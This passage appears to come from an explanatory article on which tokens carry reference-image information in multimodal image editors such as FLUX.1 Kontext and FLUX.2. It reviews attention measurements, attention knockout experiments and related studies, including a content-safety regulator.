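# Which tokens carry reference-image information in multimodal image-editing models: evidence from attention knockout, patching and related interventions

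## How an image editor combines the instruction, the reference and the output

An instruction-based image editor is a generative model that takes a written instruction and an existing picture, the reference image, and produces a new picture. The instruction may call for a small change, such as removing a lamp, or for a new scene that borrows something from the reference, such as a person or the drawing style. OmniGen (2025), and later FLUX.1 Kontext (2025) and FLUX.2 (2025) from Black Forest Labs, handle both kinds of edit with a single neural network, which processes the instruction, the reference and the unfinished output as one sequence of tokens. A token is a vector of numbers that represents a piece of text or a patch of an image.

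Because the instruction, reference and output tokens sit in one sequence, the content of the reference could reach the output by more than one route. Suppose the reference is a plain yellow square and the instruction reads "draw a chair in this color". The chair comes out yellow, although the instruction never mentions yellow. The colour information may have passed directly from the square's tokens to the chair's tokens, or it may have gone through the instruction's tokens first. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, tested FLUX.2 on tasks of this sort and concluded that colour, style and scene setting travel through the instruction's tokens, while the identity of a particular face passes directly from the reference to the output. Whether the experiments support that conclusion depends on the details of how such a network works.

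### From noise to an image

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. A diffusion transformer is a diffusion model whose network is a transformer, the same broad design that underlies language models. The FLUX models use a variant with simple arithmetic, rectified flow. In training, one takes a clean image x and random noise ε of the same size, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

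zₜ = (1 − t)x + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the image x, and at t = 1 it is pure noise ε. The network receives the mixture, the time, the instruction and the reference, and predicts the velocity, ε − x. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues report in *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) that the model's developers collected millions of examples relating a target image to a reference and an instruction.

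To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1, uses the network to predict the velocity, subtracts a fraction of that prediction, and repeats this at successively lower t. With four equal steps, each step subtracts a quarter of the current prediction. A single step would be enough if the prediction were exact, but at t = 1 the mixture contains no trace of the target. Many pictures fit the instruction and the reference, and the prediction with the smallest squared error averages over all of them, which tends to produce a blur. After the first step, the mixture is more consistent with some of these pictures than others, so the next prediction is sharper.

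Generating an image with a model of this kind typically takes 50 to 250 evaluations of the network, according to Batifol and colleagues. Developers reduce that number by distillation, which is further training that lets the model produce a comparable image with fewer evaluations. The version of FLUX.2 that Ge and colleagues studied, klein 9B, needs 4 steps after distillation, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]*.

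A variational autoencoder (VAE), a model separate from the transformer, compresses each image into a smaller grid of vectors called latents. The transformer's image tokens are patches of this grid, and the VAE's decoder turns the output grid back into pixels at the end. In FLUX.1-dev, the text-to-image relative of Kontext, each token covers 16 × 16 pixels, so a 512 × 512 image becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens (*MotifFlow*, 2026). A 1024 × 1024 image becomes 4,096 tokens.

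The compression loses little visible detail. Batifol and colleagues encoded and decoded 4,096 photographs with the FLUX autoencoder and measured a structural similarity of 0.896 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The reference tokens therefore enter the transformer with most of the picture's visible detail, including what distinguishes one face from another.

The instruction comes in by another door. A text encoder, which in klein 9B is a version of the language model Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, turns the words into text tokens. It also supplies the filler and formatting tokens that surround the words. In FLUX.2 this encoder works on the instruction alone. Before the first block of the transformer the text tokens thus contain nothing of the reference beyond what the user has put into words, and any reference content that turns up in them later must have arrived inside the transformer.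 (Qwen-Image-Edit, an editor whose text encoder also receives the reference image, lacks this property.)

### Attention over three groups of tokens

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Every token has a vector of activations, and each block adds to it. Part of the addition comes from an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The rest comes from attention, the only place where the content of one token can pass into another.

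To compute attention, the block multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key gives a score for how relevant j is to i. The softmax function turns all the scores for token i into positive weights that sum to one:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √D) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √D)

Here D is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum in the denominator runs over every token m that token i can attend to. Token i then receives the weighted average of those tokens' value vectors. For all tokens at once, the operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√D)V. Each block has several attention heads, which perform this operation in parallel. Configuration code on the documentation site Docs.rs lists 32 heads with D = 128 for klein 9B.

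In joint attention, the sequence that goes into this formula contains three groups. Text tokens belong to the instruction. Output tokens start as noise and become the new picture. Reference tokens encode the picture that the user supplied. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, describe the same three groups in FLUX.1 Kontext. Since every group can attend to every group, itself included, a block contains nine flows:

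| Receiving group (its queries attend) | From text tokens | From output tokens | From reference tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | text→text: the words give each other context | output→text: the text takes up the state of the unfinished picture | reference→text: the text takes up reference content |
| Output tokens | text→output: the instruction shapes the picture | output→output: the parts of the picture adjust to one another | reference→output: reference content enters the picture directly |
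| Reference tokens | text→reference: the instruction alters how the reference is represented | output→reference: the unfinished picture alters how the reference is represented | reference→reference: the patches of the reference give each other context |

X→Y means that the queries of Y attend to the keys of X, so information moves from X to Y. The notation in some papers is easy to misread because attention points the other way, from query to key. Ge and colleagues use the arrow as defined here, so their intervention on ref→text stops text tokens from attending to reference tokens. Yang and colleagues also use it this way in their prose, but their formula for X→Y takes the queries from X and the keys from Y, which, read literally, means that information moves from Y to X.

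In a joint-attention model, all three groups of tokens share one softmax, so blocking attention to one group always raises the weights on the others, at least slightly. Suppose an output token can attend to just one token from each group, with scores of 2 for the reference token, 1 for the output token and 0 for the text token. The attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an experimenter blocks the reference token, the weights on the output and text tokens rise to about 0.73 and 0.27. The text token then contributes three times as much as before, although the text has not changed.

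### Double-stream and single-stream blocks

Both FLUX generations stack two types of block. One type, the double-stream block, uses separate weight matrices for text and image tokens in both attention and the MLP. The text and image tokens interact only when the block concatenates their queries, keys and values and applies attention to the combined sequence. Kontext appends the reference tokens to the output tokens and processes both with the image weights, so the reference has no weights of its own.

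Kontext uses position codes to distinguish the two images. Each image token has three coordinates. The first is 0 for the output and 1 for the reference, and the other two are the token's row and column. A reference token and the output token at the same location therefore differ only in the first coordinate, which presumably makes it easy to copy unedited regions into place. Batifol and colleagues also tried joining the reference to the output along the channel dimension instead of adding its tokens to the sequence, but this worked less well in initial experiments.

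A single-stream block applies the same weights to every token, whatever its group. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) explains that single-stream blocks also compute attention and the MLP in parallel from the same input, whereas double-stream blocks run the MLP after attention. As a result, the information a token gathers by attention in a single-stream block doesn't pass through an MLP until the next block. Both types of block use joint attention, so there is no single layer where text and image interact, as Ge and colleagues point out.

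Batifol and colleagues report that FLUX.1 Kontext has 38 single-stream blocks. *MotifFlow* lists 19 double-stream blocks before the 38 single-stream blocks in FLUX.1-dev, and Kontext very likely has the same 57 blocks because Black Forest Labs trained it from a FLUX.1 checkpoint. The open-weights version, Kontext [dev], has 12 billion parameters. FLUX.2 klein 9B has 8 double-stream and 24 single-stream blocks according to the code on Docs.rs, which matches the 32 blocks over which Ge and colleagues ran one of their experiments. The larger FLUX.2 [dev], with 32 billion parameters, has 8 double-stream and 48 single-stream blocks, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face. Depth matters when comparing results because the 8th double-stream block is the last one in klein 9B but less than halfway through the double-stream blocks in Kontext.

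After FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced an open-weights editor with 5.6 billion parameters that accepts up to ten reference images, and the company's *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) followed on December 3. FLUX.2's block counts and findings about how information moves through it may not apply to either newer model.

### What lasts from one denoising step to the next

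The whole stack runs once per denoising step. At the end of each pass, the model discards the text tokens, and the sampler uses the prediction at the output positions to update the noisy latent. The next pass starts with the updated latent and the text encoder's original values for the text tokens. Ge and colleagues note that, because of this reset, they have to insert activations into the text tokens again at each of the four steps.

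If the text tokens take up yellow from the reference during the first step, the reset removes it before the second, and they have to take it up again. The output latent starts as pure noise in the first step, but it persists between steps, so from the second step on it may already contain some yellow. The text tokens can then obtain yellow from the output as well as from the reference.

The reference also normally passes through the network again at every step, which adds a lot of computation. *Token Pruning for In-Context Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) estimates that the core of joint attention takes about 4N²d operations for N tokens of width d. A reference as large as the output doubles the number of image tokens, so this part takes nearly four times as many operations.

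Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein 9b kv* describes a variant that saves the reference's keys and values and reuses them in steps 1 to 3, counting from 0. During those steps, changes in the text or the output can't alter what the reference contributes. In the ordinary klein 9B, which Ge and colleagues used, information can flow from the text and the output to the reference at every step.

### Earlier editors

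The earlier editors Prompt-to-Prompt (Hertz and colleagues, 2023) and InstructPix2Pix (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2023) built on a U-Net, a convolutional network for text-to-image generation. As Ge and colleagues summarise the two methods, the reference image came in through a fixed conditioning channel and the instruction through cross-attention. In cross-attention, the queries come from the picture and the keys and values come from the text, so information flows only from text to output and the text representation stays as the encoder produced it. Reference content therefore could not enter the text tokens. Joint attention puts everything in one sequence, and as a by-product it connects the reference image to the text tokens and adds several other connections.

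### The routes from reference to output

Reference content can leave the reference tokens only by flowing to the output tokens or the text tokens. Over many blocks, these two flows create many more routes.

The direct route, reference→output, bypasses the text tokens. In the text route, reference→text→output, one block writes reference content into the text tokens and a later block passes it to the output. In a longer variant, reference→output→text→output, the reference content first reaches the output directly, then passes into the text tokens and back to the output. This variant needs at least three blocks within one denoising step, or fewer if it spreads over two steps, because the output latent carries over from one step to the next.

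The instruction can also act on the reference tokens before the output attends to them, along the path text→reference→output. Batifol and colleagues show an edit that starts from a photograph of a complete outfit, with an instruction to extract only the skirt. The text might mark the reference tokens that cover the skirt, so that the output draws on those and neglects the rest. The visual detail would then pass directly from the reference tokens to the output, while the text determined which detail passed. Disturbing the text tokens could therefore damage visual detail in the output even if those tokens never carried it.

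In klein 9B, the reference content is in the reference tokens before the first block and must be in the output tokens after the 32nd. At each of the 31 boundaries between blocks, it can be in the instruction, reference or output tokens, so there are 3³¹ (about 600 trillion) possible paths through a single denoising step. The architecture allows all of them, though most probably carry almost no reference content.

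With two blocks the paths are few enough to list. There is one boundary, so there are three paths from the reference to the output:

- The content stays in the reference tokens through block 1 and enters the output in block 2.
- It enters the output in block 1 and stays there.
- It enters the text in block 1 and passes from the text to the output in block 2.

If an experimenter closes reference→output in block 1 alone, the second path is removed, but the first and third remain, and the chair can still be yellow. Closing reference→output in both blocks leaves only the third path. If the chair is still yellow, the color information came through the text, at least in this altered network.

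Closing reference→text in both blocks removes the third path, but the text tokens can still pick up yellow from the output. The output may take up yellow in block 1, and the text may then take it from the output in block 2. This has no effect within the same denoising step, because the model discards the text after the last block. However, the output latent may start the next step with some yellow in it, which the text can take up in block 1 and return to the output in block 2. Reference content can therefore still pass through the text even when reference→text is closed everywhere. Shutting it out completely would require closing both reference→text and reference→output in every block and at every step.

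### Global and fine-grained properties

The claim that different routes carry different content depends on a distinction between global and fine-grained properties. A global property belongs to the reference as a whole and can be put into words, such as being mostly yellow, being a cartoon or showing a parking garage. A fine-grained property depends on exact visual detail that a description would miss, such as the identity of one man's face or the layout of a particular bathroom. Ge and colleagues draw roughly this line when they contrast properties that language can express with "pixel-exact" ones. Developers were already treating the two as separate abilities. KontextBench, Batifol and colleagues' test set of 1,026 image-instruction pairs, has 63 examples of style reference and 193 of character reference. For the characters, the researchers also measured identity by comparing numerical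 descriptions of the face before and after the edit.

The boundary between global and fine-grained properties is unclear in places. Yellow is a global property, while an exact shade of yellow is closer to a fine-grained one. A photograph of a stranger contains both types, since his face is fine-grained but his apparent age or ethnicity can be described in a word. A very famous face may even count as global in practice, because a name could be enough for the model to draw it. An experiment on "identity" can therefore give different results depending on whether it tests for the same person or for anyone who fits the same description.

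### Observing a component and intervening on it

Attention weights show how strongly the output tokens attend to the reference in each block, and a decoder or a small classifier can show that the text tokens encode yellow. Neither measurement establishes what made the chair yellow. What a token receives depends on both the attention weight and the value vector it multiplies. Half of an output token's attention may fall on reference tokens whose values contain little colour information, while a twentieth falls on text tokens whose values encode yellow strongly. The colour would then come mainly from the text tokens. Information in the text tokens may also have no effect on the picture if later blocks don't use it. Ge and colleagues note this limitation of their own decoding results, which they compare to those of a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's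 activations.

An intervention changes one component of the running model and keeps the instruction, the reference and the starting noise fixed, so any difference in the picture is an effect of the change. The experimenter can block chosen tokens from attending to others. If the picture then loses a property, that is evidence that the property depended on the blocked attention, although the loss could also come from the softmax shifting attention to the remaining tokens. The experimenter can also copy in activations from another run, and a property that appears in the picture as a result is evidence that those activations can carry it by themselves.

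When blocking a route causes no loss, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose that yellow reaches the chair by both the direct route and the text route, and that either would be enough. The chair then stays yellow when only one route is blocked, whichever it is. Someone who blocked only one route at a time might wrongly conclude that neither carries colour.

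## What attention weights show without intervention

A running edit computes every attention weight anyway, so a researcher can record the weights without changing the picture. The usual summary is attention mass, the share of a query's attention that falls on a given group of tokens. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, define it for a group of queries Q and a group of keys G as

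mass(Q, G) = (1/|Q|) Σᵢ Σⱼ weight(i, j)

where i runs over the queries in Q, j runs over the keys in G, and |Q| is the number of queries. The sum over j gives one query's total weight on the group, and the rest of the formula averages that total over the queries.

Take a single output token in a toy sequence of ten tokens:

| Group | Weights from the output token | Attention mass | Share under uniform attention | Ratio |
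|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (2 tokens) | 0.06, 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Output (4 tokens) | 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Reference (4 tokens) | 0.25, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.0 |

The last two columns correct for group size. If a query attended equally to all N tokens, each would get a weight of 1/N, and a group of |G| tokens would get |G|/N. Dividing the group's attention mass by this share gives a ratio above 1 only when the group gets more attention than its size predicts. Here the reference tokens have four times the mass of the text tokens but only twice the ratio.

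The correction is larger in real editors. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that FLUX.1-dev has 512 text tokens, and FLUX.1 Kontext presumably has the same number. An edit at 512 × 512 pixels adds 1,024 output tokens and 1,024 reference tokens, so the text's uniform share is 20%. At 1024 × 1024, with 4,096 of each type of image token, it is 5.9%. A text mass of 10% is therefore half the uniform share at the lower resolution and 1.7 times it at the higher one.

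Li, Li and colleagues measured such a reversal in the text-to-image model Qwen-Image, whose text encoder leaves five fixed template tokens after the user's prompt. These template tokens received 76% of the attention from image tokens to text when prompts averaged 7.9 tokens, but only 29% when prompts averaged 82.1. Their share fell below that of the prompt tokens because the prompts were longer. A template token still got more attention than a prompt token, 6.4 times as much with the short prompts and 7.2 times as much with the long ones.

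### Attention during generation and editing

Yang and colleagues recorded attention in FLUX.1-dev, which generates images from text alone, and in FLUX.1 Kontext, which edits them. They averaged over only ten prompts. Their score for a pair of token groups is the sum of the attention weights between them, divided by the sizes of both groups. This is the attention mass divided by the number of keys, so within one sequence a group does not score higher just because it is larger.

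Attention scores still depend on the length of the whole sequence. At 1024 × 1024, the average weight is 1/4,608 in generation and about half that, 1/8,704, in editing, because the reference image adds 4,096 tokens. The same score in both tasks would therefore indicate a stronger preference in editing.

The average over all text tokens can also be low when a few of them receive strong attention. Suppose five text tokens each receive 1% of an output token's attention, about 87 times the uniform share, and the other 507 receive none. The average for the text group is then slightly below uniform. If Yang and colleagues averaged over padding as well as words, a low text score would be compatible with strong attention to a few text tokens.

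Their prose and the equations for their safety method both treat j→i as a flow from key j to query i, but their formula for the score does not. Their reference→output curve therefore very probably shows output tokens attending to the reference.

Double-stream blocks had high attention scores within token groups (text→text and output→output in generation, reference→reference in editing). Single-stream blocks had much more attention across groups, mainly text→output in generation and reference→output in editing, but in the last single-stream block almost all attention was within the output.

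The two tasks differed more in how attention changed across sampling steps. In generation, text→text and text→output led during the first three steps, and output→output led after that. In editing, reference→output in the single-stream blocks stayed dominant through most of the steps, and output→output overtook it only in the last few. Text→output played a minor part. This is limited evidence that all reference information, including colour, takes the direct route, because Yang and colleagues analysed only flows within a group and flows that end in the output. They did not analyse reference→text, the first half of the text route.

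They also perturbed individual blocks during generation. Adding noise to the text→text attention of the first double-stream block produced a plausible image that no longer matched the prompt, and later blocks did not correct the mismatch. Perturbing any one of the other double-stream blocks had little effect, but removing all of them together also produced an image that did not match the prompt. The intermediate single-stream blocks behaved similarly. So a block can have a high attention score and still be dispensable, because neighbouring blocks perform the same function.

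### A safety method built on these measurements

Yang and colleagues used the measurements to design the Unified Visual Safety Regulator, which removes unwanted content while the model runs. It compares the attention output at each output patch with stored examples of unwanted content, such as nudity, and marks the patches that resemble them. During editing, it then multiplies the marked patches' attention scores for text and reference tokens by 0.2 before the softmax, or by 0.4 in a surrounding margin. It also slightly raises the marked patches' scores for harmless output patches. During generation, it replaces nearly all of the attention output at marked patches with random noise in the early steps.

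The reported erase rate, which is one minus the share of images in which a detector still finds the content, is 91% for generation and 77% for editing. On 1,039 adversarial prompts, the regulated model produced 97 unsafe images and plain FLUX.1-dev produced 449, so the plain model would already score 57% by the same definition. The method made a larger difference in editing, where plain Kontext produced 175 unsafe edits from 207 unsafe reference images and the regulated version produced 46.

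This is good evidence that the marked patches depend on information from outside the output. It doesn't test which route an ordinary property takes, because the method weakens attention to the text and to the reference together and leaves reference→text open. If a patch loses its nudity, that content could have come directly from the reference, from text tokens that had absorbed it, or from both. Yang and colleagues also suppressed Van Gogh's style and Taylor Swift's likeness, which are closer to the properties at issue here, but their figures for these compare against FLUX.1-dev, which has no reference tokens.

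### Text and image blocks before reference tokens

Shin and colleagues had earlier examined Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), its successors and FLUX.1. These models have text and output tokens but no reference tokens, so the attention matrix has four blocks instead of nine. Shin and colleagues use "T2I" for the text→output block, where image queries attend to text keys, while Li, Li and colleagues call the same block "I2T".

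The output→output block reflected the spatial layout of the picture. The text→text block was close to an identity matrix because text tokens mostly attended to themselves. The text→output block showed which parts of the picture corresponded to which word more clearly than the output→text block did. Shin and colleagues attribute this difference to the softmax. If the sky covers 2,000 patches, each patch can place half its attention on the word "sky". In the other direction, the token "sky" has to divide its attention among the patches, so those 2,000 can receive at most 0.05% each on average.

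They also tested the blocks by replacement. They generated a picture from the prompt "a photo-realistic bear dancing in the mountain", saved its attention maps, and inserted them, in part or in full, into a run with an empty prompt. Inserting the output→output block alone preserved the bear picture's geometry. Inserting the text→text block had almost no effect, and inserting the entire map gave the closest match. For editing, they found that replacing the image queries and keys worked nearly as well as replacing the output→output block itself, with less computation.

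Kim, Park and colleagues (*ReFlex*, 2025) split FLUX's attention into the same four blocks and got a compatible result. Inserting either block with image queries (output→output or text→output) preserved the source image's structure, but inserting either block with text queries did not. They note that the model decodes only the image tokens, which the text-query blocks affect less directly.

Both experiments transferred attention weights between runs. The output→output weights describe how patches of one picture relate to one another, so they would naturally preserve layout. Neither experiment had a reference image whose colour might have entered the text tokens, so the weak effect of text queries on layout leaves open whether those queries matter for colour in an editor.

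Shin and colleagues also tested which blocks most accurately locate words in the image, using 100 prompts and object masks from a segmentation model. After smoothing, the five best blocks in FLUX.1-dev were 11, 12, 14, 17 and 18, all of them double-stream. Yang and colleagues found that attention in double-stream blocks stays largely within groups. The two results are compatible if the little attention that crosses from text to output in those blocks links words to the right regions.

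### Locating an edit in the reference and the output

When reference tokens are present, researchers can examine where the words of an instruction match the old picture and where they match the new one. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for two editors, Qwen-Image-Edit and Step1X-Edit. It calls the reference tokens the source stream and the output tokens the target stream.

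For each stream, they multiplied the attention that its tokens place on the relevant words by the attention within the stream, which spreads the signal to related patches. They averaged the result over blocks and applied a threshold to get a rough mask of the region to edit. To refine the mask, they averaged the tokens' activations inside and outside it, then assigned each patch to whichever average it resembled more.

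In Qwen-Image-Edit, He and colleagues compared these masks with masks from a segmentation model. The output tokens generally gave the better mask for instructions to add an object, and the reference tokens for instructions to remove one. Replacing an object required both. The masks refined with activations were generally better than those from attention alone, which spilled into unrelated areas or, in one example, covered only the most conspicuous part of a house.

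He and colleagues used the masks to keep the rest of the picture close to the reference. On an editing benchmark, the consistency score for objects outside the edit rose from 86.5 to 91.8, with no loss in instruction following. The result on removal matters more for the question of routes. The reference tokens come to distinguish the object that the instruction names, as one would expect if the text marks parts of the reference for later use. This does not show how the visual content of the remaining parts reaches the output.

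### Why the largest mass need not be the main route

Attention weights would rule out an information flow if they were exactly zero in every block. A positive weight shows only that the flow is possible, and the size of the weight is a poor guide to how important the flow is.

All the groups share one softmax, so an output token's attention mass on the reference can fall merely because its scores for text tokens rose. This sharing also affects defences such as DeContext, which try to protect photographs from editing by pushing the reference mass down. *Copying As Defense* (2026) points out that the lost mass must go to text and output tokens, which may already hold content from the reference.

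Attention weights also leave out the values they multiply. In the toy row above, suppose the reference tokens' values have an average component of 0.1 in the direction that makes a patch yellow, and the text tokens' values have an average component of 2. The reference tokens, with a mass of 0.40, then contribute 0.04 in that direction, and the text tokens, with a mass of 0.10, contribute 0.20.

Attention sinks are an extreme case of this. A sink is a token that consistently draws far more attention than its content seems to justify. The common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. If most of the weight goes to a token with a small value vector, the head adds almost nothing. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) counts a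 token as a sink in the diffusion models it studied when the token receives more than ten times the average attention. In FLUX.1-dev, the most frequent sinks included the text token at position 7, the last text token before the image begins, and the patch in the bottom left corner.

Li, Yang and colleagues then lowered the attention scores of the sink tokens in the 50 heads with the strongest sinks, which removed nearly all of the tokens' weight. Four measures of image quality and agreement with the prompt fell by only 0.19% on average. Setting the sinks' values to zero while leaving the weights unchanged lowered the measures by 0.71%, so the values contributed a little. Removing the 50 heads lowered the measures by 4.19%.

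Wu and Summa (2026, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*) found that the most attended token in a middle layer of SD3 received about 9.5% of all attention, several hundred times the uniform share. Almost all such tokens, called attention sinks, were text tokens. Blocking the top sink in each head left agreement with the prompt unchanged within the margin of error, but it did change the images. In a stricter version that blocked the same token in all heads, the perceptual difference from the original was 0.347, compared with 0.053 for a randomly chosen token. Blocking sinks could therefore matter for an editor that must preserve a face, even if it doesn't affect a prompt-matching score. The study did not include reference tokens.

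High attention can also be misleading about which heads matter. Li, Li and colleagues found that removing the heads that attended most to the prompt's words caused little loss.

Finally, an attention weight describes a single hop. The second hop of the text route counts as text→output, and the weights don't show that the yellow it carries came from the reference. Multiplying the masses along the path still ignores the values and everything the MLPs do to the text tokens between the two hops. With 0.6 for reference→text and 0.1 for text→output, for example, the product is 0.06, which looks negligible beside a direct mass of 0.40 but doesn't measure how much reference information the text route carries.

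Reference→output attention dominates in Kontext, while Ge and colleagues conclude that colour in FLUX.2 travels through the text. These findings are compatible even without appealing to the difference between the models. Colour may need less attention than a face or a background. To reproduce a face or a background, thousands of output patches each need their own detail from the matching part of the reference, which probably accounts for much of the reference→output attention. A colour can be the same small addition to every patch of the chair, so a few text tokens with modest attention weights could supply it.

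## Attention knockout: closing one route and seeing what is lost

Attention knockout blocks attention from one chosen set of tokens to another and makes no other change to the editing process. If the chair from the yellow-square example turns grey when the text tokens can no longer attend to the reference, its colour depended on information passing from the reference to the text tokens, even if the attention mass between them was small.

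### How to block a flow

An experimenter chooses a group of queries, a group of keys, and the blocks and denoising steps in which to separate them. In those blocks and steps, they set the score of each chosen query with each chosen key to minus infinity before the softmax. Since exp(−∞) is 0, those queries give those keys a weight of exactly zero. The model then generates the picture again from the same instruction, reference and random seed, and a person or another model checks whether the property under test is still there.

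To block reference→output, the experimenter takes the queries of the output tokens and the keys of the reference tokens. Suppose that one output token has an attention mass of 0.2 on the text, 0.5 on the output and 0.3 on the reference:

| | Text | Output | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the knockout | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| After the knockout | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0 |

The weights must still sum to one, so the softmax divides the remaining weights, 0.2 and 0.5, by 0.7. If the blocked weights sum to m, the others are multiplied by 1/(1 − m). Blocking 5% of a token's attention hardly changes the other weights, but blocking 90% makes them ten times as large.

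The effect of the knockout also depends on the value vectors. Let r be the weighted average of the reference tokens' value vectors and s the weighted average of all the others. The knockout changes what the token receives from mr + (1 − m)s to s, a difference of m(s − r). If the text tokens already hold as much yellow as the reference tokens do, r and s are similar in yellow, and blocking reference→output barely changes how much yellow the token receives. The formula covers one head in one block and leaves out how later blocks may respond to the change.

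In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced attention knockout to study how language models recall facts. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J about 1,200 unfinished sentences each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models correctly completed (here with "Apple"). They then blocked the last token from attending to the subject's name in a window of neighbouring layers, 9 in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, and moved the window through the network. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and that effect peaked in earlier layers.

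Cutting a flow in a moving window shows where in the network it matters, whereas cutting it in every block, as the FLUX.2 study did, shows only whether it matters at all. Content also has more ways around a cut in an editor with joint attention, where any token can pass content to any other, than in a language model like GPT-2. There, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so content from the subject can bypass a cut between the subject and the last position only through the tokens between them.

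*Stable Flow* (Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues, 2024) bypassed the layers of FLUX.1-dev one at a time to find which ones changed the picture most when removed. Bypassing a layer closes every route in it at once, so unlike attention knockout, this method can't show which route caused the change.

### The edits and the judge

Ge and colleagues assembled 2,875 edits for FLUX.2 klein 9B, in five families:

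| Family | Edits | Reference images | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object addition | 789 | Scene photographs from the dataset SUN397 | Add a named object |
| Object removal | 726 | Scene photographs from SUN397 | Remove a named object |
| Human customisation | 140 | 10 people from the benchmark DreamBench++ | Show the person in a new situation |
| Colour transfer | 320 | 8 solid colours | Draw a named object "in this color" |
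| Style transfer | 900 | 18 drawn people or animals, and 18 photographs of real counterparts | Show the subject doing something new |

The colour family combines 8 colours, 8 objects and 5 random seeds. The style family combines 18 subjects, 5 instructions and 5 seeds, for 450 edits with drawn references and 450 with photographs.

The instructions never name the property under test. For scenes, this meant choosing objects carefully, because an object can reveal its surroundings. Claude Opus 4.7, the language model that proposed the objects, was told to avoid such hints, such as a "lava plume" for a photograph of a volcano.

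Ge and colleagues ran two separate knockouts across every block, one blocking reference→text and the other blocking reference→output. They scored the results only for the colour, style and human families. They also ran the knockouts on object-addition edits, but show these only as examples because they saw no clear property to grade. The paper's abstract says the text carries colour, style and scene setting to the output, but of these, its knockout rates cover only colour and style.

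Claude Opus 4.7 also judged the results. For each edit it received the reference, the normal edit and the edit with one flow blocked, and answered a yes/no question about the property. Every rate in the study is a share of such verdicts, with a 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions. For a share p of n verdicts, and with z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

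Under this formula, the intervals around the rates fit samples of 320 colour edits, 450 style edits and 90 human edits. The 450 are presumably the edits with drawn references, and the 90 probably come from the 10 people and the 9 instructions that DreamBench++ provides for each person.

### What each cut destroyed

The table gives the share of edits in which the property disappeared, with the interval in brackets:

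| Blocked flow | Colour | Style | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference→text | 86.2% (82.0–89.5) | 97.3% (95.4–98.4) | 45.6% (35.7–55.9) |
| reference→output | 13.4% (10.1–17.6) | 16.4% (13.3–20.1) | 76.7% (67.0–84.2) |

The colour result is striking because blocking reference→text still lets the output tokens attend to the coloured square in every block, yet in most edits they did not take the colour directly from it. In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, a pillow that should have been red came out grey. In another, a clip-art elephant became a realistic one.

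The results were different for fine detail. In an edit of a bathroom, the model drew a different bathroom when Ge and colleagues blocked reference→output attention, but kept the same one when they blocked reference→text attention.

The style instructions all begin with "A photograph of", even when the reference is a drawing, so they contradict the style being tested. If the text tokens can't attend to the reference, nothing in them offsets the word "photograph", and the direct route from reference to output would have to override the instruction. The 97.3% figure may therefore overstate how much style depends on the text route when the instruction is neutral. But with reference→output blocked, the cartoon style survived in 376 of 450 edits despite the word "photograph", which is good evidence that the text tokens can carry it.

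The test of "style" was also narrow. The judge decided only whether a picture had become less cartoonish and more photographic, so the result doesn't show whether the text route could carry the difference between, say, an ink drawing and a watercolour.

### Why identity depends on both routes

When the text tokens could not attend to the reference, 41 of 90 people (45.6%) became unrecognisable. Ge and colleagues write that blocking the text side "barely changes" identity and that identity skips the text tokens entirely, but this loss is hard to reconcile with either statement.

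Errors by the judge probably account for only a small part of this. When Ge and colleagues blocked the reference only from the tokens that spell out the instruction, the judge, using the same question, reported a lost identity in 7.8% of edits. That figure should have been higher if the judge often mistook an unchanged person for someone else.

One likely reason for the loss is that recognising a person depends partly on properties that words can describe. The judge's question covered face, hair and build. In one published example, blocking reference→text made a girl look younger and changed the colour of her shirt. If the text tokens normally supply age or hair colour and the reference tokens supply facial details, losing either could make someone look like a different person.

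The text tokens might also help select which parts of the reference image the output uses. The instruction refers to "the man in this image", and text tokens that cannot attend to the image may be worse at directing the output to that man.

The counts support the view that some edits need both routes. Cutting reference→text destroyed identity in 41 edits and cutting reference→output destroyed it in 69, for a total of 110. If both rows of the table cover the same 90 edits, at least 20 of them must have lost identity under each cut. The same calculation for style gives at least 62 of 450 edits. For colour, the losses add up to 319 across 320 edits, so the two sets of losses need not overlap.

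The identity figures are also the least certain in the table. The Wilson interval assumes that the 90 verdicts are independent, but they come from only 10 people, and some faces are surely harder to preserve than others, whatever the instruction. If the result depended entirely on the person, the effective sample size would be 10. All the experiments in the paper took about 18 hours on H200 chips, so testing a few hundred more people would take little computing time.

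### Opposite questions for the two cuts

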